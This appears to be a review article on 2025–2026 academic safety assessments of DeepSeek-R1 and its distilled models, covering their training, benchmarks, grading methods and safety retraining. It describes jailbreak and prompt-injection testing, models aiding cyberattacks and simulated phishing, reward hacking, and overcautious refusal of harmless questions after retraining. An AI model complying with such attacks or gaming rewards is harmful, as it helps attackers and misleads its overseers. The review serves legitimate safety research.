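# Academic safety assessments of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models in 2025

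## How the models were made and how their safety was scored

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, with weights that anyone can download and run. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It shows these steps to the user between a pair of think tags. The full model, R1, has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also released six smaller "distilled" models, which it made by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. They are named by size, so R1-70B has 70 billion parameters. In early 2025, several research groups studied whether R1 and the distilled models refuse harmful requests as reliably as comparable models do. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from three University of California campuses and Cisco Research,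 compared R1 and R1-70B with five other models. *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the universities of Washington, Georgia and Chicago, tested R1, all six distilled models and five reasoning models from other developers.

Zhou's team asked whether reasoning models refuse plainly malicious requests, whether stronger reasoning makes their unsafe answers more harmful, whether their refusals hold up against deliberate attacks, and whether the reasoning text is less safe than the final answer. Jiang's team also addressed a practical problem. Reasoning models write too much per request for people to grade their output at scale, and nobody knew how well automatic graders worked on that kind of text.

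R1 and the distilled models differ a great deal in what safety training they had received, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing this.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model that had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, mostly Chinese and English, but not trained further. A base model continues text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse them. DeepSeek also made an ordinary instruct model, DeepSeek-V3, by training V3-Base to follow instructions and, usually, to refuse harmful ones. R1 and V3 therefore share a base model, and neither is an earlier version of the other, although R1's training reused some of V3's data.

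Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the route from V3-Base to R1. Most of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek's algorithm draws 16 outputs for every question and compares each output with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

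Here $r_i$ is the reward for output $i$, and $A_i$, its advantage, measures how far that reward is above or below the group average. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. For mathematics and code, the reward follows simple rules that do not account for harm, such as whether the final answer matches the reference or the program passes its tests.

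DeepSeek first applied this recipe to V3-Base with no other preparation. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and took four steps:

1. It fine-tuned the model on several thousand examples of long reasoning in a conversational, first-person style. This was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses.
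2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It sampled many solutions from the model that came out of step 2, kept the correct ones, added examples of other kinds of writing, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the resulting set of about 800,000 samples.
4. It ran reinforcement learning again, for 1,700 steps, this time with general requests as well as reasoning tasks.

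DeepSeek used an explicit safety reward only in step 4. No simple rule can check whether a reply to a general request is helpful or harmless, so DeepSeek trained two models to supply the reward. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts, each with a model-written response labeled safe or unsafe under DeepSeek's guidelines, and it scores one response at a time. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, whereas the safety model scores the entire response, including the reasoning text, so some of the safety training did target the reasoning.

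It is harder to say how much safety training R1 got from this. The 106,000 labelled prompts were used to train the reward model, and they affected R1 only through that model's scores. Guo and colleagues used those scores in just the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training against a preference model can lead to reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without getting better. This stage had a pool of 12,000 harmlessness prompts. If it kept the earlier batch size of 32 questions per step, those 400 steps covered about 12,800 questions of every kind, including mathematics and code, so R1 probably trained on only some of the 12,000.

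### How DeepSeek made the distilled models

DeepSeek made the distilled models by fine-tuning six existing models for two to three passes over the same set of about 800,000 samples from step 3. It ran no reinforcement learning on them, so the safety reward model never scored their output during training. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to improve the distilled models substantially, but it aimed only to show that distillation works and left that further training to other researchers.

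The samples are mostly technical. Mathematics accounts for 395,285 of them and code for 211,129, which together make up three quarters of the set. Another 177,812 are general, and the rest cover science and logic puzzles. The order of the steps suggests that the distilled models did not copy R1's own refusals, because the reasoning samples came from the model as it stood after step 2, before the safety reward was applied. The general samples partly reuse V3's fine-tuning data and may well contain some refusals. Guo and colleagues mention writing, factual questions, translation and software work among the contents, but document no safety portion.

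So whatever tendency to refuse a distilled model has must come largely from its starting checkpoint, the exact model from which DeepSeek trained it, or from refusals that happened to be among the general samples. The starting checkpoints were these:

| Distilled model | Starting checkpoint | Kind of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base |
| R1-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base |
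| R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base |
| R1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base |
| R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base |
| R1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Instruct |

The papers use "base" for whichever model training started from, which makes the difference in the last row easy to miss. DeepSeek lists all six checkpoints under the heading "Base Model", and Zhou and colleagues call Llama 3.3 the "safety-aligned base model" of R1-70B.

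The distinction decides what a before-and-after comparison can show. To find that distillation weakened a model's refusals, one needs a "before" that had refusals to weaken. Only R1-70B has one. Meta had already trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, DeepSeek then fine-tuned that very model, and a drop in the safety rate from one to the other is a change that the fine-tuning brought about. (The safety rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a grader judges safe.)

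R1-8B, by contrast, was trained from the base model Llama-3.1-8B on DeepSeek's reasoning samples. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started from the same base model but received Meta's instruction and safety training. If R1-8B refuses less often than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a developer can use that result to choose the safer model. The result cannot show that distillation removed anything, because R1-8B never had Meta's safety training. The same limit applies to the four Qwen-based models and, more loosely, to R1 and V3, which were trained differently from the same base model.

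### The design of Zhou et al.

Zhou and colleagues mainly compared two reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and R1-70B with Llama 3.3. They also tested QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, and two closed models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5. The February 2025 draft did not include QwQ or Gemini 2.5. They published the final version, with all seven models, at the IJCNLP-AACL conference in December 2025.

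The models faced seven sets of prompts. Four of the sets come from CyberSecEval, a collection of cybersecurity tests.

| Test | What the model receives | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Harmful requests in 314 risk categories, taken from government regulations and company policies | 5,694 |
| CyberSecEval, MITRE | Requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each attack technique | 377 |
| CyberSecEval, code interpreter | Requests to run malicious code or escape a sandbox | 500 |
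| CyberSecEval, spear phishing | Instructions to deceive a simulated victim over several turns | 200 |
| XSTest | Harmless requests that sound harmful | 250 |
| WildGuard | Jailbreak prompts | 810 |
| CyberSecEval, prompt injection | Tasks with hostile instructions planted in the input | 251 |

A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request worded to get past a model's refusals, for instance by presenting it as research for a novel. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction into material that the model has to process, such as a web page or an email, and hopes that the model will follow it. For both kinds of attack, the study reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw the harmful response, so lower is better. XSTest checks for excessive refusal using harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly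 on harmful requests.

OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the judge, labeling each response. On AIR-Bench, MITRE and the code interpreter tests, it was instructed to label a response safe only if nothing in it helped with the malicious request. Outright refusals and replies that steered the user to something harmless both counted as safe. A phishing conversation counted as safe only if the tested model attempted no attack in any turn. For R1 and R1-70B, the judge also graded the reasoning text separately from the final answer, using the same instructions.

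Unsafe replies can range from a vague hint to a working plan, so Zhou and colleagues measured how much help they gave. On AIR-Bench, they took the questions that both models of a pair had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, ArmoRM and QRM, which predict how helpful a response is. In the phishing test, Llama 3.3 graded each attacker's persuasion, rapport and argumentation from 0 to 5. This measure has a minor weakness, because Llama 3.3 was also one of the models under test and so graded its own attacks.

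The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels, on which the other results depend, against 240 responses they labelled by hand. These were the responses of four models (R1, R1-70B, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini) to 60 requests sampled from AIR-Bench and MITRE. GPT-4o agreed with 232 of the hand labels (96.7%). If anything, it was slightly harder on o3-mini, the other OpenAI model, than on the rest. It rated 70.0% of o3-mini's responses safe, against 73.3% for the human graders, but was more lenient than they were on the other three models, at 45.6% against 43.3%. Some of its errors were trivial, such as marking an empty response as unsafe. The sample contained no jailbreaks, injections or phishing conversations, and the study gives no separate accuracy figure for reasoning text, so one has to assume that GPT-4o was about as accurate on those parts.

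### The design of SafeChain

Jiang and colleagues evaluated 12 reasoning models: R1, the six distilled models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, Sky-T1, Skywork-o1 and QwQ. They left out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI does not show users the reasoning text. The evaluation takes up the first half of their paper, which is named after a training set of safe reasoning examples that they built afterwards. The QwQ results in the two studies are for different versions of the model, since Jiang's team tested QwQ-32B-Preview and Zhou's team tested the later QwQ-32B.

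The models responded to 310 requests from StrongReject, a set of direct requests that violate usage policies, and 250 jailbreak prompts chosen at random from WildJailbreak. Language models wrote the WildJailbreak prompts, using tactics from real conversations in which users tried to get around a chatbot's limits.

Jiang and colleagues tested four ways to judge whether a response was safe. They collected 360 responses from six of the models, labelled each by hand as safe, unsafe or unsure, and discarded the unsure ones, which left 272. The simplest method, searching a response for stock refusal phrases, was right 70.2% of the time. OpenAI's moderation tool was right 80.5% of the time, and a judge model from the HarmBench benchmark 80.9%. Llama-Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, was the most accurate at 88.2%, and they used it from then on.

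An accuracy of 88.2% means about one error in eight, and the true error rate is probably higher because nearly a quarter of the responses were excluded as hard to classify. All of the test responses also came from StrongReject, so the judge's accuracy on jailbreaks is unknown. The 88.2% and 96.7% figures don't show that GPT-4o is the better judge, because the two judges graded different responses from mostly different models. Both figures are a reason for caution about small differences between models in either study.

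The studies also judged different parts of the response. Jiang's main scores cover the reasoning text and the final answer together, while Zhou's cover only the final answer. If a model works through a method for breaking into a network in its reasoning text and then declines to help, the response would count as safe in Zhou's main table but could count as unsafe in Jiang's. The two studies' safety rates therefore can't be used to check each other unless the reasoning and the final answer are scored separately, which both teams did in additional analyses.

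Jiang and colleagues ran a further test on the one true before-and-after pair, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and R1-70B. GPT-4o decided which of two responses to the same request was safer. They also compared R1-70B with the base model Llama-3.1-70B in this way. The test used 350 pairs that the team selected with the help of the safety judge's flags, so the results apply to a filtered set of requests, not the full benchmarks.

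### Three ways to count safe responses

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it can refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. Jiang and colleagues therefore tested the models in two ways. In the greedy runs, the model always chose the most likely next token and gave one response to every prompt in the full sets. In the sampled runs, it gave five responses to each prompt in smaller sets (60 prompts from StrongReject and 50 from WildJailbreak), with randomness set to each developer's default. R1's default was more random (a temperature of 1) than the distilled models' (0.6), so the greedy runs give a cleaner comparison between them.

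Write $s_i = 1$ if response $i$ to a prompt is safe and $s_i = 0$ if it is not, for $K$ responses in all. The study then defines three scores for the prompt:

$$\text{Safe@1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i$$

$$\text{ConsSafe@}K = 1 \text{ if } \sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i \ge \frac{K}{2}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{Safe@}K = 1 \text{ if every } s_i = 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Safe@1 is the share of responses that are safe. ConsSafe@K is 1 if at least half of the K responses to a prompt are safe and 0 otherwise, while Safe@K is 1 only if all K are safe. For example, if a model answers one prompt five times and three of the answers are safe, Safe@1 is 60%, ConsSafe@5 is 1 and Safe@5 is 0. The percentages in the study's tables are averages over all prompts.

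Safe@1 and Safe@5 differ most when a model responds inconsistently to the same request. Suppose one model always refuses 60% of harmful requests and always answers the other 40%, while a second gives three safe responses and two unsafe ones to every request. Both have a Safe@1 of 60%, but the first has a Safe@5 of 60% and the second has a Safe@5 of zero. A user who regenerates the second model's response four times will therefore get an unsafe answer to any harmful request.

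## Did distillation weaken refusals?

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and R1-70B are the only true comparison of a model before and after distillation. R1-70B gave fewer safe answers than Llama 3.3 to plainly harmful requests in English, but it resisted jailbreak prompts somewhat better.

### Llama 3.3 before and after

Zhou and colleagues ran both models through all of their tests.

| Test | Measure | Llama 3.3 | R1-70B |
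|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Safety rate | 52.9% | 46.0% |
| MITRE | Safety rate | 27.1% | 22.3% |
| Code interpreter | Safety rate | 70.4% | 43.2% |
| Spear phishing | Safety rate | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts | Attack success rate | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Prompt injection | Attack success rate | 25.1% | 39.0% |

The largest drop is on the code interpreter tests, where Llama 3.3 handled about 352 of 500 requests safely and R1-70B about 216. The AIR-Bench drop is smaller, but with 5,694 requests it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The MITRE difference is about 18 responses out of 377, which could be due to chance. The phishing test could not show much of a decline because Llama 3.3 already attacked in 96% of conversations.

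Fine-tuning made the model more willing to answer some kinds of questions and less willing to answer others. R1-70B was more than 20 points less safe than Llama 3.3 in some AIR-Bench categories, such as security risks, but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity. It also refused slightly more of the harmless questions in XSTest, 4.4% compared with 2.4% for Llama 3.3.

The rise in successful prompt injections comes entirely from direct injections, where the user writes the hostile instruction. Their success rate rose from 15.8% to 33.7%. Indirect injections, which arrive in outside material such as a web page, succeeded 58.2% of the time against both models. These tests measure which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, so they are only loosely related to refusals.

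Zhou and colleagues write that R1-70B compromises the original model's safety "consistently in all the safety tests", but their own jailbreak result contradicts this. About 61 fewer of the 810 jailbreak prompts succeeded against R1-70B than against the original model, a difference too large to attribute to chance. This may be because reasoning gives the model a chance to detect a disguised request. Zhou and colleagues did find cases where a reasoning model identified the danger in its reasoning text and then answered more safely. Still, neither model resists jailbreaks well. The February abstract listed poorer safety after distillation as one of four key findings, which the final version keeps in its text but omits from its abstract.

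In SafeChain's side-by-side test, Llama 3.3 also did better than R1-70B. GPT-4o compared 350 pairs of responses and judged Llama 3.3's safer in 45.7% of them and R1-70B's safer in 32.3%. Jiang and colleagues had filtered the pairs, so these figures are not safety rates. R1-70B won 76.6% of comparisons against the base model, Llama-3.1-70B. They suggest that this advantage comes from the safety training Meta had given Llama 3.3. If so, distillation removed only part of that training's effect.

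### Safety across the six sizes

Jiang and colleagues report that safety improves with model size. The table gives the safety rates from their runs with greedy decoding and the share of StrongReject prompts for which all five sampled responses were safe.

| Model | StrongReject | StrongReject, all five safe | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2% | 11.7% | 48.8% |
| R1-7B | 36.4% | 15.0% | 49.6% |
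| R1-8B | 46.6% | 18.3% | 48.8% |
| R1-14B | 42.8% | 26.7% | 54.8% |
| R1-32B | 50.5% | 31.7% | 57.2% |
| R1-70B | 55.3% | 33.3% | 67.2% |

The middle column shows that the refusals are unreliable. In the sampled runs, 60.0% of R1-70B's responses to StrongReject were safe, but all five responses were safe for only a third of the prompts.

Size may not be the reason the larger distilled models tended to score higher. The lowest-scoring models, R1-1.5B and R1-7B, came from base models specialized in mathematics, and the highest-scoring, R1-70B, was the only one that started from an instruct model. R1-14B is an exception to the trend on StrongReject, where it scored below R1-8B.

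The trend also depends on the test. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested the five smaller distilled models before retraining them. On StrongReject, the average harm score fell from 0.62 for R1-1.5B to 0.25 for R1-32B, which agrees with Jiang's result. But on 254 harmful prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, R1-1.5B fully refused 78.2% and R1-32B only 49.6%. R1-1.5B also refused 18.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, against 4.8% for R1-32B, so some of its refusals were indiscriminate.

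### The Chinese-language comparison

In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecommunications company China Unicom tested all six distilled models in Chinese, using a benchmark called CHiSafetyBench. One part of the benchmark has multiple-choice questions about which content is risky. The other has questions that a model should decline, and measures how often it refuses and how often its reply is harmful. Each cell below gives the instruct model's result first and the distilled model's second.

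| Distilled model | Instruct model | Accuracy on risky content | Refusal rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 51.5% / 54.4% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 15.8% / 7.1% |
| R1-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 70.0% / 66.5% | 64.2% / 60.5% | 7.1% / 3.0% |
| R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 69.2% / 76.5% | 60.7% / 59.4% | 3.7% / 3.0% |
| R1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.6% / 81.9% | 63.9% / 59.4% | 0.0% / 1.3% |
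| R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87.7% / 82.1% | 63.7% / 62.9% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| R1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 87.4% / 82.6% | 52.5% / 55.1% | 6.9% / 3.5% |

Accuracy was lower for four of the distilled models and higher for two, and the reported mean fell from 76.17% to 74.00%. The mean harm rate improved from 5.58% to 3.13%. Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom interpreted the results as a general loss of safety through distillation, with the lower harm rate as a partial exception.

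The instruct model is the "before" version only in the last row. In the other rows, two developers separately trained the same base model. The largest accuracy gap, almost ten points for R1-14B, therefore means only that Alibaba's training produced a better score on this benchmark than DeepSeek's.

The results are mixed for the one valid pair, R1-70B and Llama 3.3. R1-70B was less accurate at spotting risky content, but it refused slightly more often and its harm rate was half as high. The refusal rate fell from 25.9% to 19.8% on questions about discrimination and rose from 72.2% to 81.2% on questions about violations of values. The China Unicom team suggests that Llama 3.3 had been trained on little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's samples improved its Chinese. If so, the gains are weak evidence about refusals in English, where Zhou's and Jiang's teams found a decline.

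### Can harmless reasoning data weaken refusals?

DeepSeek's training samples were mostly mathematics and code. Zhou and colleagues attribute the distilled models' loss of refusals to an effect Qi and colleagues described in 2023, in which fine-tuning a model even on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Zhou's team compared only finished models and did not test it.

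Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct experiment in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They fine-tuned the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, both of which already refused most harmful requests. Each was trained on 10,000 examples of reasoning about mathematics, code and general problems, written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. A keyword search flagged 146 of the examples, nearly all because chemistry or science questions mentioned ricin. The team then posed 300 harmful requests and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response fulfilled the request.

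After fine-tuning, the share of harmful responses roughly doubled, from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. Scores on graduate-level science questions changed by no more than three points. The team knew the exact starting checkpoint and controlled the training data, so the fine-tuning must have caused the increase in harmful responses.

Zhu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, to see what had changed inside the models. After fine-tuning, one classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but another could no longer predict whether the model would refuse. So the models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but that information no longer governed their responses.

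To test this account, they measured how far fine-tuning had moved each layer $\ell$ along a "safety direction" $\hat{S}_\ell$, which they computed from the average difference between activations for refusals and for compliant answers:

$$d_\ell = (h_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}}) \cdot \hat{S}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the layer's activation, and a negative $d_\ell$ means movement away from refusal. They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on such movement:

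$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \gamma \cdot \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} d_\ell^2$$

The first term is the usual training loss, $M$ is the set of layers to protect and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. After fine-tuning on the same reasoning data with this penalty, the rate of harmful responses was 10.0% for the 3B model and 11.3% for the 7B model, no higher than before any fine-tuning. This supports the idea that refusals weaken as a side effect of learning to reason, and that a developer can prevent it. But the penalty had drawbacks. Science scores ended two to four points below the original models', and the 7B model became safer partly because it wrote long reasoning less often.

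The effect is not universal. Zhu and colleagues counted it as present only when safety fell and reasoning held up. Two runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did not meet that test, nor did runs on Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral's Ministral 3. Failing the test does not always mean that refusals survived, as Gemma's safety results were mixed and its mathematics scores fell. Ministral is the clearest counterexample to the effect because its harmful responses did not increase, although its reasoning got much worse. The experiment shows that harmless reasoning data can weaken refusals in an instruct model. It does not establish how much of R1-70B's decline has this cause, since R1-70B is ten times larger than the bigger of the two affected models and DeepSeek trained it on about 80 times as many examples.

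Comparisons of released models are less informative. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026) tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful requests, including several distilled models and their counterparts. They conclude that distillation systematically weakens safety, but their results vary by model. When an attacker added text imitating the opening of the model's own reasoning to the prompt, distillation appeared to make R1-32B more resistant and made little difference to R1-7B and R1-14B. On one set of requests, the same attack succeeded 58.6% of the time against the distilled 70B model and 7.9% of the time against its counterpart.

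The comparison behind that last, striking gap has two problems. Li and colleagues name Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the counterpart, but DeepSeek started from Llama 3.3. They also count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning text or the final answer is harmful, so a distilled model can fail in two places and an instruct model in only one.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared an instruct version and a reasoning version of the open model OLMo 3, both made from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. On one benchmark, 3.9% of the instruct version's final answers were unsafe, compared with 7.6% of the reasoning version's. On another, the figures were 9.8% and 15.3%. Latif and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the reasoning training, because the two versions also differ in training data and objectives.

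### What retraining says about the cause

Several teams retrained distilled models on safety examples to restore refusals. How much reasoning ability the models lost depended heavily on how the teams wrote the examples. This suggests that learning to reason and learning to refuse are not inherently incompatible.

Jiang and colleagues built their SafeChain training set from 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half of them harmful. R1-70B answered each prompt five times, and the team kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard rated all five responses safe. This left 40,000 examples, each with reasoning text and an answer. For comparison, the team paired the same prompts with short, safe answers from GPT-3.5.

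SafeChain, whose examples use the model's usual format, raised R1-7B's safety rate on StrongReject from 36.4% to 53.4% and left most of its reasoning intact. Its score on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench stayed at about 39%. The short GPT-3.5 answers restored refusals, raising the safety rate to 95.2%, but cut the programming score to 14.5%.

SafeChain's filter may explain part of its weakness. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, point out that requiring five safe responses favors prompts that a model already handles well. If a model answers a prompt safely 60% of the time, the prompt has only a $0.6^5$, or about 8%, chance of being kept, so the filter removes most of the prompts on which the model most needs practice. When Lee's team retrained R1-7B on SafeChain, its safety rate on StrongReject rose by 9 points, about half the gain Jiang's team had found.

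RealSafe-R1 takes a stricter approach, using 15,000 training examples that are all refusals of harmful requests. R1 wrote these refusals, including the reasoning, after being told to refuse anything clearly illegal or unethical. ThinkSafe instead has each distilled model write its own examples. The researchers tell the model that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, keep the responses that Llama-Guard rates safe, and train the model on them with the instruction removed. They also include ordinary responses to harmless prompts. The table shows R1-8B before and after each kind of retraining.

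| Training set | StrongReject | Harmless XSTest questions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 46.6% → 62.3% safe | 90.8% → 97.6% fully answered | LiveCodeBench, 40.4% → 40.5% |
| GPT-3.5 answers | 46.6% → 98.1% safe | Not tested | LiveCodeBench, 40.4% → 17.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 | Harm score 0.36 → 0.00 | 90.8% → 56.8% fully answered | LiveCodeBench, 33.1% → 30.1% |
| ThinkSafe | 46.0% → 73.5% safe | 0.4% → 1.6% refused | Average of four tests, 67.7% → 67.6% |

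The teams used different judges and settings, so only the changes within a row are reliable. SafeChain's XSTest figures come from the RealSafe-R1 study. SafeChain and ThinkSafe each used a version of Llama-Guard both to select training examples and to grade the results, which may make their results look better than they are.

RealSafe-R1 has the best StrongReject result, but much of it comes from refusing too readily. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals of safe questions "slight", which is hard to reconcile with their figures. The retrained R1-8B fully answered just over half of the harmless questions, and the retrained R1-7B only 9.6%, down from 90.0%. The researchers suspect the cause is a lack of harmless requests in the training data. ThinkSafe and SafeChain both include such requests, and neither led to many false refusals.

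China Unicom's team retrained R1 and the six distilled models on about 50,000 examples, a mixture of safety instructions and reasoning problems. Averaged over the distilled models, accuracy on risky content rose from 74.0% to 83.1%, the refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and the harm rate halved to 1.6%. Programming scores fell by at most 4.1 points. The paper gives the refusal gain across all seven models as 18.39 points, but its table shows a rise from 60.54% to 68.93%, or 8.39 points. The retrained models may also refuse harmless requests, which the evaluation did not include.

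Given these results, reasoning and refusing are probably compatible. DeepSeek documents no safety portion in its training set, and adding a modest number of suitable examples afterwards made the models safer with little loss of reasoning ability. This does not show that distillation had removed refusals. R1-1.5B, R1-7B and R1-8B came from base models with no safety training, contrary to Lee and colleagues' assumption that their models retained safety knowledge from such training. These models' ability to write sound refusals on request must have come from pretraining or from DeepSeek's own samples. Of the four teams, only China Unicom's retrained R1-70B, the model that had refusals from Meta's safety training to lose. Its harm rate in Chinese fell from 3.5% to 0.9%, which would be expected whether distillation had erased that training or only overridden it.

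## R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 and with closed models

R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so comparing them means comparing how each was trained from that base. R1 was safer than V3 on some tests and less safe on others. Among closed models, whose weights are private, OpenAI's o3-mini was much safer than R1 on most tests, but Google's and Moonshot's models often were not.

### R1 and V3

Three groups tested both R1 and V3. Zhou and colleagues used their English test sets. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, used CHiSafetyBench, the Chinese benchmark that the China Unicom team later applied to the distilled models. DeepSeek reported its own tests in a safety report added to the later version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1*.

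For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 Chinese questions on each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. GPT-4o labeled each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection. DeepSeek then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. The DeepSeek figures in this table are for the models without the company's external filter, which can withdraw a response.

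| Test | Measure | V3 | R1 | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | Safety rate | 38.8% | 51.6% | R1 |
| MITRE | Safety rate | 14.6% | 7.4% | V3 |
| Code interpreter | Safety rate | 82.2% | 49.6% | V3 |
| WildGuard jailbreaks | Attack success rate | 84.6% | 73.9% | R1 |
| Prompt injection | Attack success rate | 34.3% | 40.2% | V3 |
| CHiSafetyBench, risky questions | Refusal rate | 59.8% | 67.6% | R1 |
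| CHiSafetyBench, multiple choice | Accuracy | 84.2% | 71.4% | V3 |
| DeepSeek's questions | Unsafe responses | 17.6% | 25.2% | V3 |
| DeepSeek's questions with jailbreaks | Unsafe responses | 36.4% | 85.9% | V3 |

In Zhou's results, which model was safer depended largely on the subject of the request. R1 was safer than V3 in 15 of AIR-Bench's 16 broad categories, by as much as 30 points on political uses. The exception was security risks, where V3 was safe 55% of the time and R1 50%. V3 also did better on the MITRE and code interpreter tests, which are entirely about cybersecurity. In the code interpreter tests, R1 helped with 70% of the requests about what to do after breaking into a system, compared with 10% for V3. R1 did better there only on requests to escape from a container, an isolated environment for running code. R1 may have done worse on cybersecurity because its reinforcement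 learning rewarded working code without regard to harm, but Zhou's team did not test this.

In the China Unicom results, R1 refused more often than V3 but did not clearly give fewer harmful answers. V3's harm rate was only 0.43%, or about two responses, and R1's was zero. V3's answers to most of the questions that only R1 refused must therefore have been harmless. Both DeepSeek models refused less often than any of the 12 other Chinese models in the refusal test.

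R1's lower multiple-choice score may partly reflect how it formatted its answers. One question asked whether posting evidence that a disputed reef belongs to the Philippines counts as inciting separatism. R1 stated China's official position instead of choosing an option, and Zhang and colleagues describe this reply as safe. If they scored such replies as wrong, R1's accuracy understates its ability to recognize risky content.

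DeepSeek's results are harder to reconcile with Zhou's. V3 and R1 were almost equally unsafe on discrimination (20.3% and 19.7%), but R1 was much worse on harmful behavior (32.5% against 17.5%). Cybersecurity alone can't explain the conflict, because DeepSeek's harmful-behavior category includes self-harm and privacy violations, on which Zhou's team found R1 safer.

DeepSeek reports that R1 and V3 scored within about two points of each other on five of six public benchmarks. On the sixth, HarmBench, R1 scored 35.0% and V3 scored 67.0% without the filter. DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which have little to do with dangerous assistance. Researchers at Cisco reported in early 2025 that R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts.

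### Possible reasons for the conflict

The three groups used different prompts, languages and grading rules, so any explanation is conjecture.

One reason the results differ may be how each evaluation defined a safe response. Zhou's judge counted a response as safe only if it gave no help at all with a malicious request, whereas DeepSeek's also counted relevant answers that acknowledged the ethical risk and cautioned the user. If V3 tends to answer with a warning, it would score badly under Zhou's definition and well under DeepSeek's.

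R1's reasoning text may also lower its safety scores. Unlike Zhou's main scores, DeepSeek's appear to cover R1's reasoning as well as its final answer, since the company lists separate benchmark scores with the reasoning hidden. This is at best a partial explanation, because R1 still scored below V3 on HarmBench with the reasoning hidden, at 58.0%.

Language may matter too. DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave five points for a safe response, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe response. If $s$ is the percentage of safe responses and $r$ the percentage of rejections, a model's score out of 100 is

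$$\text{score} = s + 0.8r$$

Without the filter, V3 scored 75.3 across the 50 languages and R1 scored 74.2. Applying the same formula to the Chinese and English results gives 80.8 for V3 and 73.7 for R1. V3 therefore leads by about seven points in those two languages and by about one point across all 50.

The jailbreak results conflict the most. Zhou's jailbreak prompts often disguise the request, and R1's reasoning sometimes exposed the disguise. DeepSeek attached ready-made templates to its questions, which may exploit R1's reasoning more effectively. In *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models and found that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable than ordinary ones to attacks on their reasoning. That fits DeepSeek's result, but a tendency across many models doesn't show which of these two is safer. To distinguish between these explanations,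 researchers would need to give both models the same prompts and grade R1 with and without its reasoning text.

### Are closed models safer?

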